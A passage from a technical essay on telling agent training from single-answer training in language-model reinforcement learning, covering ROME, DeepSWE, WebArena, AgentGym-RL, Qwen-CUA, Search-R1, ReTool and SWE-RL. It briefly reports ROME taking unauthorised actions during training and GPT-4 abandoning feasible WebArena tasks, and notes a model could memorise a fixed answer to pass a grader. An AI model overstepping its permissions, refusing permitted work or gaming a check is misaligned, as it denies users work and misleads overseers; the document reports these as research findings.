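| 7 | Check both cases | 0.90 |
| 8 | Submit | 1.00 |

The right edit gets more credit than the wrong one only because it came later. For the same reason, the wrong edit gets more credit than the sensible step of reproducing the bug. The formula uses no information about the quality of any turn. Giving early actions less weight reduces noise because, in a long episode, they tend to be less closely connected to the result.

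Discounting by token would be impractical because a coding episode can contain many thousands of tokens, and with the same γ, a token only 200 places before the end would receive less than a billionth of the reward. Discounting by chunk leaves even the first turn with a useful share.

Wang and colleagues also use chunks to correct for a mismatch between two versions of the model. Because generation and training run in parallel, the model that generated an episode may be slightly older than the one being trained. The update adjusts for this with the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the same text. ROME's algorithm takes the geometric mean of that ratio over all the tokens in a chunk, which keeps one unusual token from distorting the update. In tests on a small part of the training data, the chunk-level method was more stable than the team's baseline and solved more tasks.

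For the hardest tasks, where complete attempts almost never succeed, the team starts the agent partway through a successful episode, after the harness has replayed the first chunks. In one version, the starting point is near the end of the episode at first and moves back as the agent improves. In another, which the team found more efficient, training starts from several points at once. Some of ROME's training episodes may therefore contain only a few new turns, and an inspector who sampled a handful could underestimate how long the agent's tasks were.

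ROME resolved 57.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.3% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model of the same size, and 65.2% for the 480-billion-parameter version. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, ROME scored 24.7% and Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 13.5%. Because ROME went through so many earlier stages, these results do not show how much the chunk-level credit contributed. Wang and colleagues also report that, during training, the agent sometimes took unauthorised actions that its tasks did not call for.

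### Tokens and turns

R1's responses and these coding episodes have similar token limits but very different turn limits. The figures below are those limits and the lengths that R1's responses reached.

| System | Tokens | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, training limit | 32,768, later 65,536 | 1 |
| R1, average on contest problems | 8,793 | 1 |
| R1, hardest contest problems | More than 18,000 | 1 |
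| DeepSWE, evaluation limit | 64K | 100 |
| Golubev and colleagues, first training limit | 65K | 40 |
| Golubev and colleagues, second training limit | 131K | 80 |
| Liufu and colleagues, evaluation limit | 64K | 100 |

The closest match is between R1-Zero and Golubev and colleagues' coding agent. R1-Zero finished training with a limit of 65,536 tokens for a single turn. The coding agent began training with almost the same limit but could spread its episode across 40 turns, so an inspector could not distinguish the two by token limit alone. Their actual lengths probably overlap too. Together AI found that extending the context beyond 32K tokens raised DeepSWE's score by at most 2 points, so most of the tasks it could solve seem to have fit within 32K. R1's longest answers could also approach that length.

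The DeepSWE team had earlier built DeepCoder, which writes competition programs in a single answer. They evaluated it with a limit of 64K tokens, the same limit they later gave their 100-step agent. Token limits in single-answer training and agent training don't measure quite the same thing, since an agent's context also holds file listings and error messages.

Tokens and turns can also change independently. During DeepSWE's training, the average length of its responses fell while the number of steps rose. The agent learned to use about 2,000 tokens to locate a bug and only 100 or 200 for a routine step such as a search. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) describes a coding agent whose average episode grew from 18 to 25 turns during training. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which aims to make coding agents more efficient, reports that training a 30-billion-parameter model on the shortest successful episodes cut its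 tokens by 29% but its steps by only 10%.

An inspector should count the turns after which the model receives new information from outside. This count measures the model's opportunities to adjust its plan to events, which is close to what distinguishes an agent. It is also harder to inflate or shrink by changing style, since more verbose reasoning doesn't add turns. If a harness replies "continue" after each paragraph, those turns don't count because the reply contains no new information.

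Some evidence supports this choice. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, a critic, to estimate the final reward at every token of a search agent's episodes. In the typical episode, 89.5% of the variation in the estimate was between turns (exchanges with the environment) rather than within them. This was one run of one agent, but it suggests that turns are a natural unit, not just a convenient one.

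The count should come from logs of actual episodes, because a limit can be far above normal use. Ren and colleagues' sample had 16,323 turns in 2,048 episodes, or about eight per episode. Training logs cover only training, though, and an agent may later run under a different limit. The coding agent in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* trained with a limit of 80 tool calls, and its developers later evaluated it on a harder benchmark with a limit of 150.

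Counting turns doesn't measure duration, which matters for Cohen and colleagues' definition of a long-term planning agent. DeepSWE could take 100 steps in evaluation, but its training excluded any episode with more than 20 minutes of generation. It is plainly an agent, but its training did not reward plans that take weeks. An inspector applying the definition would need to record time as well as turns.

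### What the three signs make of DeepSWE and ROME

The **episode horizon** correctly classifies both as agents. One line in rLLM, the DeepSWE developers' software, shows the difference from answer checking. The mathematics example loads an environment called `SingleTurnEnvironment`, while the DeepSWE example loads `SWEEnv`. The developers' vocabulary is less helpful for telling the two kinds of training apart. *rLLM* (Tan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls reasoning models the simplest form of language agent, and Golubev and colleagues describe a mathematics answer as a degenerate case of multi-turn interaction, in which the environment returns nothing. Both descriptions are reasonable, but an inspector who searched a codebase for the word "agent" would find it in code for single-answer training.

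**Credit assignment** gives different results for the two systems, even though they do the same kind of work for the same kind of reward. ROME's training divides credit among chunks, so the sign correctly indicates an agent. DeepSWE's training, like R1's, gives every token the model wrote in an episode the same advantage, so the sign wrongly indicates tool AI.

Ren and colleagues' experiments show that the problem is more general. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to search for information, with a single reward at the end of each episode, using several rules for assigning credit. GRPO, which credits all tokens equally, reached 39.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches. PPO, which assigns credit token by token, reached 40.9%, and their own method, which assigns it first to turns and then to tokens, reached 48.1%. All three runs produced search agents, but the sign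 would have missed the one trained with GRPO. The turn-based method's higher score gives developers a reason to adopt it, so the sign might miss fewer agents in future, but it would still be detecting a preference among algorithms.

Using **intermediate checks** as a sign of agent training would misclassify DeepSWE and ROME as tool AI, because their graders score only the final patch. R1, which is a tool, had no intermediate checks either, so this sign does not distinguish it from the two agents.

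The sign also depends on where an inspector draws the boundaries between episodes. In Liufu and colleagues' training, a failed patch leads to a second attempt that starts with the first attempt's test results. If the two attempts are separate episodes, each has one check at its end. If they form one episode, the first check is intermediate and the sign changes to "agent", even though the code is the same. The training also sets the credit for any message with a malformed tool call to −5, however the episode ends. On the strictest reading, that is an intermediate check, and an inspector who counted it would classify the run correctly because of a syntax rule.

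## WebArena and AgentGym-RL: web agents rewarded on the final result

Software projects usually have their own tests, but few websites come with a way to test whether a visitor has completed a task, so someone has to write a check for each one. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes checks for 812 tasks. Later projects have reused these checks, and some have used them for training.

Zhou and colleagues built working copies of four kinds of site: an online shop, a discussion forum, the code-hosting service GitLab and the back office of a store. An agent controls a browser by clicking, typing and opening web addresses, and it receives the new page after each action. The task writers aimed for requests that would take more than two actions. In 2023 the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample.

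### Three kinds of check

WebArena can check the agent's reply, the browser's final address, or the resulting state of a page or site. In outline, three of its graders do this:

```
def grade_reply(answer):
    return 1 if answer == "Samantha Jones" else 0

def grade_address(browser):
    return 1 if browser.url == MY_MERGE_REQUESTS else 0

def grade_state(site):
    url, body = find_latest_post(site)
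    return 1 if "/f/nyc" in url and "a car in NYC" in body else 0
```

The first is for a task where the agent must name the customer with the most cancellations. The agent has to find the store's order records and count, but the grader only compares its final message with a stored name. The code is nearly the same as DeepSeek's mathematics grader, but slightly simpler because it doesn't have to recognise equivalent expressions. For less predictable answers, WebArena has two looser versions. One accepts any reply that contains the stored text, and the other uses a language model to judge whether, for example, "2 hour 58 minutes" means the same as "2h58min".

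The second task is to check the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user. The grader compares the browser's address with that of the GitLab page that lists them.

In the third task, the agent must post a forum question asking whether the user needs a car in New York. After the agent stops, the grader finds the newest post, opens its page and extracts the text. It then applies the same kind of text matching as in the first task, but to text from the site instead of the model's reply.

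A task can combine several checks. The harness multiplies their scores, so one failure reduces the total to 0, according to *webchorearena_scorer*, OpenJarvis' documentation of a program that runs the checks.

The forum check presupposes that something acted. *UI-Mate* (2026) makes this an explicit rule for training tasks. If E₀ is the starting state, E* a completed state and R the grader, then every task must satisfy

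R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1.

When a task is scored on the site's state, an agent can't earn the reward with a reply alone, because the site must change from its initial state, E₀. A string match checks only the reply. The records in WebArena's store are the same at the start of every attempt, so "Samantha Jones" is always the right answer, and a model that trained on the task often enough could memorise it and skip the browsing. An agent can also answer WebArena's impossible tasks without opening a page, because the correct reply is "N/A". When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks.

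### When a script would pass the same check

Unlike a string match, a state check therefore shows an inspector an effect that the developer wants the system to have, such as a new post, a deleted review or an order. A grader that matches the name "Samantha Jones" could equally be checking the answer to a trivia question.

Even so, something other than an agent could have changed the state. A short, fixed script could log in to the forum, submit the question about the car and pass. Web developers often test their own sites this way, running a script that fills in a form and then checking that the new record exists. A model could also write the whole script in one response, which the harness would run once before the grader examined the site. That would be single-answer verification, even though the grader checks changed state.

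The forum task is easy to script because the request contains all the necessary information. Another WebArena task is to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan a route between them on a map and add the route to a file on GitLab. Each step depends on what earlier pages contained, so a script would have to be much more complex. The address check is the easiest to pass, since anyone who knows how GitLab forms its addresses need only open one page.

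*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares browser agents with agents that call a website's programming interface directly. It applies WebArena's string and page-content checks to both because neither check requires a particular path. For navigation tasks, it instead requires the agent to return text that appears only on the destination page, so these tasks are also graded by string match.

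*WebArena Verified*, a revised benchmark, audited all 812 tasks and replaced loose text matching with stricter comparisons. The *Evaluation* page in ServiceNow's documentation explains that every task checks the agent's final response. Tasks that involve navigating or changing something typically also check the network requests the browser sent, while tasks that only retrieve information may not. An inspector could use the network checks to sort tasks roughly by whether they require action, but a script's requests would appear in the same network record as an agent's.

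Some graders refer directly to an agent's actions. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), an episode earns a reward of 1 only if the model's turns contain valid browser commands, the model marks the task as done, and a judge model grades it as successful. That grader would be hard to explain as part of a mathematics exercise. But a developer could easily move the format check into the harness, so its absence from a grader is little evidence against agent training.

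### AgentGym-RL

Zhou and colleagues built WebArena to evaluate agents, and others later trained agents on it. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training framework from Fudan University and ByteDance that covers five environments. These are WebArena, a search environment for factual questions, a text version of Minecraft's crafting system (TextCraft), a grid of rooms and doors (BabyAI) and a simulated science laboratory (SciWorld). In each, the model acts for up to N turns, and the environment then supplies one outcome reward between 0 and 1. The main experiments use GRPO.

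For WebArena, Xi and colleagues left out tasks that create, edit or delete content so they could run many attempts in parallel efficiently. They kept 372 tasks for training and 50 for testing. The omitted tasks, such as the forum post, have the graders that give the clearest evidence that a system took actions. An inspector who read only the remaining graders would probably find mostly checks for a matching answer or web address, although the system they scored could spend 15 turns clicking through websites.

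The finished model plainly adjusts to what it finds. In one example, the task was to open a popular thread on a Pittsburgh forum and subscribe. The trained agent followed a bad link to an error page, went back, searched for the forum, opened a thread and subscribed, finishing in seven turns. The untrained model clicked the same piece of text over and over until it reached the limit. (Subscribing changes the site a little, so the exclusion of such tasks may not have been complete.)

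### A turn limit that changes during training

In AgentGym-RL's published outline, the loop `for i in range(max_rounds)` limits the length of an episode. Changing `max_rounds` does not change the grader. If `max_rounds` were 1, the model would have to answer before it received any search results, so the search environment would become single-answer verification.

Xi and colleagues tested two fixed turn limits in the search environment. With a limit of 10, reward rose faster at first and then collapsed as the model began taking repetitive and unproductive actions. With a limit of 5, training was stable but improvement levelled off. They attribute the collapse partly to the difficulty of assigning credit over long episodes. As in DeepSWE's training, a longer episode can contain more useless turns, which a final success would reinforce.

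Their solution, ScalingInter-RL, starts with a low limit and raises it in stages. If hₜ is the limit in one stage, then the next is

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + δ

where δ is the increase, and the change comes after a set number of training steps. For WebArena, the limit was 8 turns at first, 12 after 80 steps and 15 after 160. The conference version of *AgentGym-RL* gives the limits for every environment. The scores below are percentages for a model with 7 billion parameters.

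| Environment | Fixed turn limit | Staged turn limits | Score before training | Score, fixed limit | Score, staged limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 15 | 8, 12, 15 | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 |
| Search | 5 | 5, 8, 10 | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| TextCraft | 30 | 10, 20, 30 | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| BabyAI | 20 | 6, 13, 20 | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 |
| SciWorld | 20 | 10, 15, 20 | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 |

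Raising the turn limit in stages helped in all five environments. In four of them, the fixed limit equaled the final staged limit, so the improvement there came from starting with short episodes, not from allowing longer ones. The evidence for WebArena is weak because the four-point gain amounts to two tasks on a 50-task test, and the 2025 paper gives the fixed-limit score as 22% in its table but 16% in its text. The exact schedule seems to matter little, since seven variants in the search environment scored between 36.8% and 39.1%. The best variant ended at 15 turns.

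One training run can therefore have several horizons. Suppose a rule applied only to training with episodes of more than 10 turns. The WebArena run would have been exempt for its first 80 steps and covered from then on, with the same model, tasks and graders throughout. An inspection in the first week of a long run could miss the change. The inspector would need the whole schedule and some way to confirm that the developer followed it, because a limit is easy to edit and δ need not be fixed in advance. Developers also have an engineering reason to start with short episodes, so a low limit early in training is not evidence that they are trying to evade the rule.

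As with the coding agents, the turn limit can change after training. Xi and colleagues trained the fixed-limit search agent with 5 turns and tested it with 10. When they varied the limit at test time, every model they tried, including those they had not trained, did better with more turns.

### Qwen-CUA

AgentGym-RL's web agent is small, and its WebArena score is now far out of date. Alibaba's Qwen team and the research group XLang Lab describe a much larger system in *Qwen-CUA* (2026). The model has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time. It receives only screenshots and acts only through the mouse and keyboard, so it can in principle operate any program that a person can.

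The developers built about 40,000 tasks, each with a starting state and a program that checks the result. After each episode, the program inspects the computer's state and returns a reward between 0 and 1, with partial credit for some tasks. It accepts any sequence of actions that reaches the right state. Before reinforcement learning, the developers ran eight attempts at each task and kept only the tasks with mixed results, to avoid the uninformative groups that had limited DeepSWE's training.

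| Benchmark | Qwen3.7 | Qwen-CUA | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop tasks) | 73.3 | 86.2 | 78.7 | 83.4 |
| WebArena | 46.2 | 64.2 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (long workflows), fully completed | 2.5 | 18.5 | 13.9 | 20.3 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement over Qwen3.7. During reinforcement learning in the last round of training, the score on held-out tasks rose from 0.734 to a peak of 0.770. As with ROME, much of the model's skill came from earlier stages, which here used human demonstrations and episodes by stronger models.

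Turn counts are also hard to compare between systems. On OSWorld 2.0, Qwen-CUA took an average of 218.9 turns per task, compared with 83.5 for GPT-5.5 and 105.7 for Claude Opus 4.8. Much of the gap may come from the interface, because Qwen-CUA performs one action per turn and the other two can perform several. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on a newer family of desktop and web agents trained with GRPO, describes the same kind of batching as a way to save computation. A developer could therefore lower the turn count without making the tasks easier. That makes the count a poor basis for comparing two companies' systems, although it is still somewhat informative, since a model that commits to five clicks at once can't adjust after the first.

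An inspector who sampled Qwen-CUA's training records without the code that made them could also mistake one long episode for several short ones, each with its own reward. Screenshots take up so much context that Qwen-CUA keeps at most 20 and replaces older ones with a line of text. For training, the developers cut each long episode into slices that fit this limit and give every slice the reward from the end of the episode.

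### The three signs applied to web agents

Episode horizon correctly classifies both AgentGym-RL's web agent and Qwen-CUA as agents. Even the shortest WebArena stage allows 8 turns, and the model receives a new page after each action. The sign works here because it only requires an episode to have more than one turn. A stricter threshold would run into the problems with schedules and batching.

Credit assignment wrongly indicates tool AI for both, as it did for DeepSWE. AgentGym-RL trained its web agent with GRPO, which, like Qwen-CUA's algorithm, assigns one advantage to all the tokens the model wrote. In AgentGym-RL, a single argument, `method="grpo"`, sets the algorithm. Xi and colleagues also trained agents in three of the other environments with PPO, for which credit assignment would indicate "agent". The PPO agents scored lower, but they did the same tasks for the same rewards as the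 GRPO agents.

Neither reward rule uses intermediate checks, so this sign is wrong as well. An inspector might not notice, however, because searching either codebase for scoring functions that run partway through a task would turn up something. AgentGym-RL's loop receives a score from the environment after every turn, but each score overwrites the previous one, so only the last counts. Qwen-CUA's developers built long tasks from phases and wrote a check for the end of each phase, but they used those checks to build the tasks, and the reward depends only on the final state.

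Some web training rewards progress along the way. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) breaks each task into conditions that a program can check in the site's own records, and measures progress as the weighted share of conditions that hold. For the forum post, a developer might require that the agent has opened the New York forum, that the form contains the question, and that the post exists. With equal weights, an agent that met the first two conditions would have made two-thirds of the progress and already earned reward for it. The sign would be correct for this run, but only because its developers found a single final reward too sparse for long tasks. Xi and colleagues had the same difficulty with long episodes but changed the turn limit instead, which this sign does not detect.

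## Search-R1 and ReTool: an answer check after a tool-using episode

In the spring of 2025, two projects trained models to use a tool on tasks that can also be attempted without one. Search-R1 gives the model a search engine for factual questions, and ReTool gives it a Python interpreter for mathematics problems. Each project scores only the final answer and includes a comparison run without the tool. These pairs of runs are a good test of an inspector's signs of agent training, because the task stays the same while the kind of episode changes.

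### A perfume and a coin problem

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on two public sets of factual questions. The models could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and received three passages per query. One test question asks for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. The comparison model, which had no search engine, identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The table below shows the Search-R1 episode, and its last column shows how training would treat the same text.

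| Text | Source | Counts in the training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Curious fragrance information" | Model | Yes |
| Passages that name Britney Spears | Search engine | No |
| Query: "Britney Spears birthplace" | Model | Yes |
| Passages that give McComb, Mississippi | Search engine | No |
| Query: "McComb, Mississippi location" | Model | Yes |
| Passages about the city | Search engine | No |
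| Answer: "McComb, Mississippi" | Model | Yes |

The model also wrote a line or two of reasoning before each query and before the answer. It needed the result of the first query to write the second. The third query was unnecessary, and Jin and colleagues interpret it as the model checking its own conclusion.

In *ReTool* (2025), Feng, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write and run code while it reasons. One of their math problems uses coins worth 1, 10 and 25 cents and a "greedy" method that always picks the largest coin that doesn't exceed the amount left. For 42 cents, this method takes nine coins (one 25, one 10 and seven 1s), although six would do (four 10s and two 1s). The problem asks how many amounts from 1 to 1,000 cents the greedy method makes with the fewest possible coins.

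1. The model writes a script that compares the two counts for a few amounts.
2. The sandbox returns an error, because the script calls a function named `greedy` without defining it.
3. The model remarks that the functions must be in the same scope and writes a corrected script.
4. The sandbox returns 9 and 6 for 42 cents, and equal counts for the four other amounts.
5. The episode ends with the answer 610, which is correct.

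Feng and colleagues had given the model no examples of repairing faulty code. The repair in turn 2 depended on an error message from outside the model, much as the second query about the perfume depended on a Wikipedia passage.

### The same check at the end

In outline, the two graders are:

```
def grade_search_r1(episode, reference):
    answer = find_marked_answer(episode)
    return 1 if answer == reference else 0

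def grade_retool(episode, reference):
    answer = find_boxed_answer(episode)
    return 1 if equivalent(answer, reference) else -1
```

ReTool uses the same grading rule as DeepSeek-R1 does for mathematics, except that a wrong answer scores −1 instead of 0. Under GRPO, this difference would have no effect, because scores of 1, −1, −1 and 1 give the same advantages as scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1. ReTool uses PPO, which does not compare attempts with one another as GRPO does, but the reward still depends only on whether the answer is right. Feng and colleagues chose not to reward code for running without errors, partly to avoid giving the model a target it could exploit.

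Search-R1's grader is simpler than DeepSeek's. It compares strings, so it needs no algebra. Jin and colleagues also left out DeepSeek's format reward because their model already kept to the format. Neither function contains a variable for the number of searches or script runs. An inspector who saw only these few lines would probably guess that Search-R1 was the most basic question-answering system of the three.

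*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same objective with and without tools, and treats training without tools as the special case where the harness does not allow code.

### Where the code differs

Since the graders are so alike, an inspector has to look at the program that produces the episode. Search-R1's harness works roughly like this:

```
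def run_episode(model, question, max_actions):
    text = INSTRUCTIONS + question
    for i in range(max_actions):
        output = model.write(text, stop_at=[END_OF_QUERY, END_OF_ANSWER])
        text += output
        if has_query(output):
            text += search_engine(get_query(output))
        elif has_answer(output):
            break
        else:
            text += "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."
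    return text
```

Without the two lines that handle a query, the run would be single-answer verification. ReTool's harness does the same for code. It pauses the model at the end of each script, runs the script and adds the output or error message. Both projects store the whole episode as one long text and sometimes call it a "response", so an inspector could easily mistake a record with several turns for a single answer.

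Jin and colleagues set the **turn limit**, `max_actions`, to 4. The final answer counts as one action, so the model can search at most three times before answering, as it did for the perfume question. The prompt nevertheless includes the sentence "You can search as many times as you want", so a prompt is poor evidence of the horizon. Feng and colleagues give no turn limit for ReTool, only a maximum of 16,384 tokens. ReTool's episodes became shorter during training, from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, because short scripts replaced long calculations by hand. R1's single answers to contest problems were longer on average, so a token count would probably rank the two systems in the wrong order.

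Each project defines its tool in a few sentences of English in the prompt. For example, ReTool's prompt explains that an external sandbox will run any Python the model puts between two markers. So an inspector who searched the code for a formal list of tools might not find one.

The presence of a tool also doesn't prove that the model uses it. When Cheng and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model a Python sandbox without further training, it averaged 0.00 calls per attempt, and its accuracy on a set of hard contest problems fell from 66.0% to 58.0%. So the inspector again needs to check the logs of actual episodes.

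### The mask on returned text

The most distinctive difference is in the training loss. A Search-R1 episode includes passages that the model did not write. If the update covered those too, a correct answer about Britney Spears would also train the model to recite the Wikipedia article on McComb. Jin and colleagues therefore give each token yₜ a mask value Iₜ, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the search engine returned it. Without the terms that limit the size of each update, the loss is

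L = −(1 / Σ Iₜ) × Σ Iₜ Aₜ log p(yₜ)

where Aₜ is the token's advantage and p(yₜ) is the probability the model gave it, considering all the earlier text. A returned token contributes nothing to either sum. The model can still use the passage when it writes the next query, because the mask affects only the update.

Jin and colleagues trained the same models with and without the mask. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% accuracy with the mask and 34.3% without it, and the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% with it and 26.2% without it. ReTool masks the interpreter's output for the same reason. *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a general framework for training agents, includes an equivalent mask in its basic training formula.

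For an inspector, the mask may be more useful than the grader. In R1's training, the model writes everything after the prompt, so the mask would be all 1s. A block of 0s in the middle of an attempt means that something other than the model supplied that text. The text could be trivial, such as the fixed sentence about rethinking, so the inspector would still need to read it. A developer could hide the pattern by removing the mask, but in this case that would lower accuracy by nearly nine points, and the returned passages would remain in the logs.

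### What the tools added

Jin and colleagues tested Search-R1 on seven sets of factual questions, five of which were not used in training, and counted only exact matches as correct. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model are averages over all seven sets.

| Method | Trained by reinforcement learning | Searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No | None | 18.1% |
| Search-o1 | No | Chosen by the model | 20.6% |
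| Retrieval-augmented generation | No | One, fixed | 30.4% |
| R1-style training | Yes | None | 27.6% |
| Search-R1 | Yes | Chosen by the model | 43.1% |

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program uses the question as the search query and puts the retrieved passages in the prompt, so the model makes no decisions about searching. Search-o1 prompts a model to search as it reasons, without training it to do so, and at this model size it did worse than the fixed search. After training, the model that chose its own searches did much better than the fixed search, so the training seems to have taught it to search well. However, no baseline combines reinforcement learning with one fixed search, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from searching several times and how much came from training on text that contains the answer.

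Feng and colleagues trained ReTool in two stages. They first had a language model rewrite written solutions to mathematics problems, replacing the manual calculations with code and the code's output, and trained on the results. They then used reinforcement learning. The text-only model used for comparison also began with supervised training, but on solutions without code.

| Model | Reinforcement learning steps | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
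|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 26.7% | – |
| Supervised stage with code | 0 | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Text-only training | 1,080 | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| ReTool | 400 | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The model improved far more with the interpreter than without it, in less than half as many training steps. By the end of training, about 98% of its answers included code, and the code was nearly five times as long as at the start and appeared earlier in the answer. The grader did not directly reward any of these changes.

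Both scores are now far out of date. TRICE, Cheng and colleagues' 2026 successor to ReTool, also uses only an answer check, on problems hard enough to make code worthwhile. Its 30-billion-parameter version scored 99.2% on AIME 2025 with the sandbox and 89.2% without it. The model it started from scored 88.8% without tools, so nearly all the improvement on this contest depends on the harness supplying the sandbox.

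Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, put worked examples of searching in the training prompts and gradually removed them. They report 49.1% on five question sets with a 7-billion-parameter model, against 38.2% for Search-R1. The comparison is loose. Ye and colleagues say they used live Google results for all models, but their Search-R1 figures are identical to those Jin and colleagues published for a weaker version of the system that searched the old copy of Wikipedia.

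Their grader does reveal the search tool. One-fifth of the reward is for format, and a model that never searches loses a tenth of that share, or 0.02 out of 1. The grader in *Harness-1* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reveals more. The search agent can take 40 turns, and its final reward includes a bonus for using a variety of tools and a penalty for taking many turns. An inspector could identify such a run from the reward formula alone. But Search-R1 and TRICE show that a developer can train a capable tool-using model without any of these reward terms.

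### Is this multi-turn training?

Researchers disagree about what to call such systems. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) complain that some papers describe "tool-augmented single queries" as multi-turn. They call these methods "pseudo-multi-turn" and contrast them with work in truly interactive environments. Their examples are other papers, but the description also fits Search-R1 and ReTool, which insert tool use into a question-and-answer pair. Wang and Ammanabrolu's own experiments use text adventures, simulated households and software repositories. In a text adventure, "go south" moves the player, and every later command depends on the player's new location.

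On this view, Search-R1 and ReTool are both tool AI, one with a search engine and the other with a calculator. Each system answers a person's question and then stops. A search changes nothing in Wikipedia, and the right answer is the same before and after the episode. Retrieval-augmented generation also consults outside text before answering, and few people would call a system an agent for running one automatic search. ReTool's scripts mostly do calculations and checks that R1 would write out in words. If R1 is a tool when it writes a 9,000-token answer without code, it seems odd to call ReTool an agent for writing a shorter answer with two scripts.

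Other researchers class these systems as agents. *Agent-R1* counts solving grade-school arithmetic with a code sandbox and answering factual questions with a search engine as agent tasks, alongside household simulations and online shopping. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls Search-R1 "agentic" because the model learns when to search, what to search for and how often. Verma (2026) takes a middle position in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, where the chapter on Search-R1 is titled "The Bridge to the Agent".

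The best argument for "agent" is that the reward strengthens the model's ability to use one result to choose its next action. The perfume episode succeeded because the model did this, and Search-o1's low score suggests that an untrained model of this size does it badly. The skill may also carry over to other tools and tasks. Ye and colleagues trained models to use a search engine and a Python interpreter by the same method. TRICE, trained only on mathematics, improved by 11.7 points on a programming benchmark when it could use its sandbox. Cheng and colleagues also conclude that the interpreter is "not merely a calculator", since TRICE used code more often to explore a problem, for example by working out small cases to find a pattern, than to do precise arithmetic.

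Search-R1's training seems to be agent training, though on a very small scale. The finished system is a weak agent at most, with four actions and no way to alter anything. Aguirre would probably still class it as tool AI because it has so little autonomy, and it is far from being a long-term planning agent in Cohen and colleagues' sense. ReTool is harder to classify because what a Python interpreter can do depends on its sandbox. With network access and a disk that persists between scripts, the same harness would give the model much of what a coding agent gets from a shell. An inspector who wants to know how much more than a calculator such a system can do should check those permissions, which appear in neither the grader nor the training algorithm.

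### Applying the signs to both systems

**Episode horizon** marks both as agents, since new information reaches the model between turns. On Wang and Ammanabrolu's view, these are false alarms. Raising the threshold from two turns to, say, ten would stop Search-R1 from counting as an agent, but it would also make the classification of mathematics systems depend on their coding style. Before building TRICE, Cheng and colleagues trained two versions of a small model, each to imitate a different larger model. Both versions had the same kind of sandbox and answered the same contest problems. One learned to run many short scripts and averaged 29.3 calls per problem, while the other learned to write long, self-contained programs and averaged 1.2.

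**Credit assignment** depends on a setting. Jin and colleagues mainly used PPO, with a critic that estimates the final reward at every token. With their settings (no discounting, and the full final reward counted at every step), the formula for the advantage reduces to

Aₜ = R − V(sₜ)

where R is the final reward and V(sₜ) is the critic's estimate given the text so far. Suppose the estimate is 0.2 when the model starts its first query and 0.7 once the passage about McComb has arrived. If the answer is right, the first query gets credit of 0.8 and the text after the passage starts with 0.3. The reward is divided unevenly among turns, which points to an agent. Jin and colleagues also trained Search-R1 with GRPO, which gives every turn the same credit and so points to tool AI. PPO scored higher with one version of the 7-billion-parameter model (43.1% against 35.0%) and slightly lower with another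 (38.5% against 39.6%), so performance does not clearly favour either algorithm. ReTool used PPO, so this sign marks it as an agent.

Neither Search-R1 nor ReTool uses **intermediate checks**, which points to tool AI, as it did for the coding and web agents. That could change, since Huang, Hou and colleagues raised a search agent's average score from 51.25 to 54.34 by adding credit for individual searches (*Beyond Outcome Rewards*, 2026).

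## SWE-RL, Kimi-Dev and PivotRL: agent skills trained one step at a time

An inspector could recognise Search-R1 and ReTool as agent training from the harness, even if not from the grader. The harness is less useful for recognising SWE-RL, Kimi-Dev and PivotRL, because in each the model receives a prompt, writes one output and gets a score, with no interaction before the check. All three still train the skills of a coding agent, and Kimi-Dev and PivotRL both led to working multi-turn agents.

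The developers chose this design for ordinary engineering reasons, mainly to save computation. A forty-turn episode takes far longer to generate than one output, requires a copy of the software project to stay available throughout, and yields only a single reward at the end. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that reinforcement learning on coding agents often becomes unstable or collapses once episodes exceed a few dozen steps.

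### SWE-RL: comparing a patch with the real one

A month after DeepSeek released R1, a team at Meta tried to extend its method from competition problems to real software. Competition programs are short and easy to run, but real projects take a lot of computing power to run, and many come without a ready environment for their tests. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) therefore grades the model's patch by comparing it with the one the project's maintainers accepted, without running any code.

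The team collected public GitHub activity from 2015 to August 2024 and copied 4.6 million repositories. They filtered this data down to about 11 million pull requests (proposed code changes), then selected good examples linked to bug reports. Each prompt contains the bug report and the full text of the files the real patch changed. It also contains some relevant files the patch didn't change, because without them the model learned to edit every file it received.

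In outline, the grader does this:

```
def grade_swe_rl(response, real_patch):
    patch = extract_patch(response)
    if patch is None:
        return -1
    return similarity(patch, real_patch)
```

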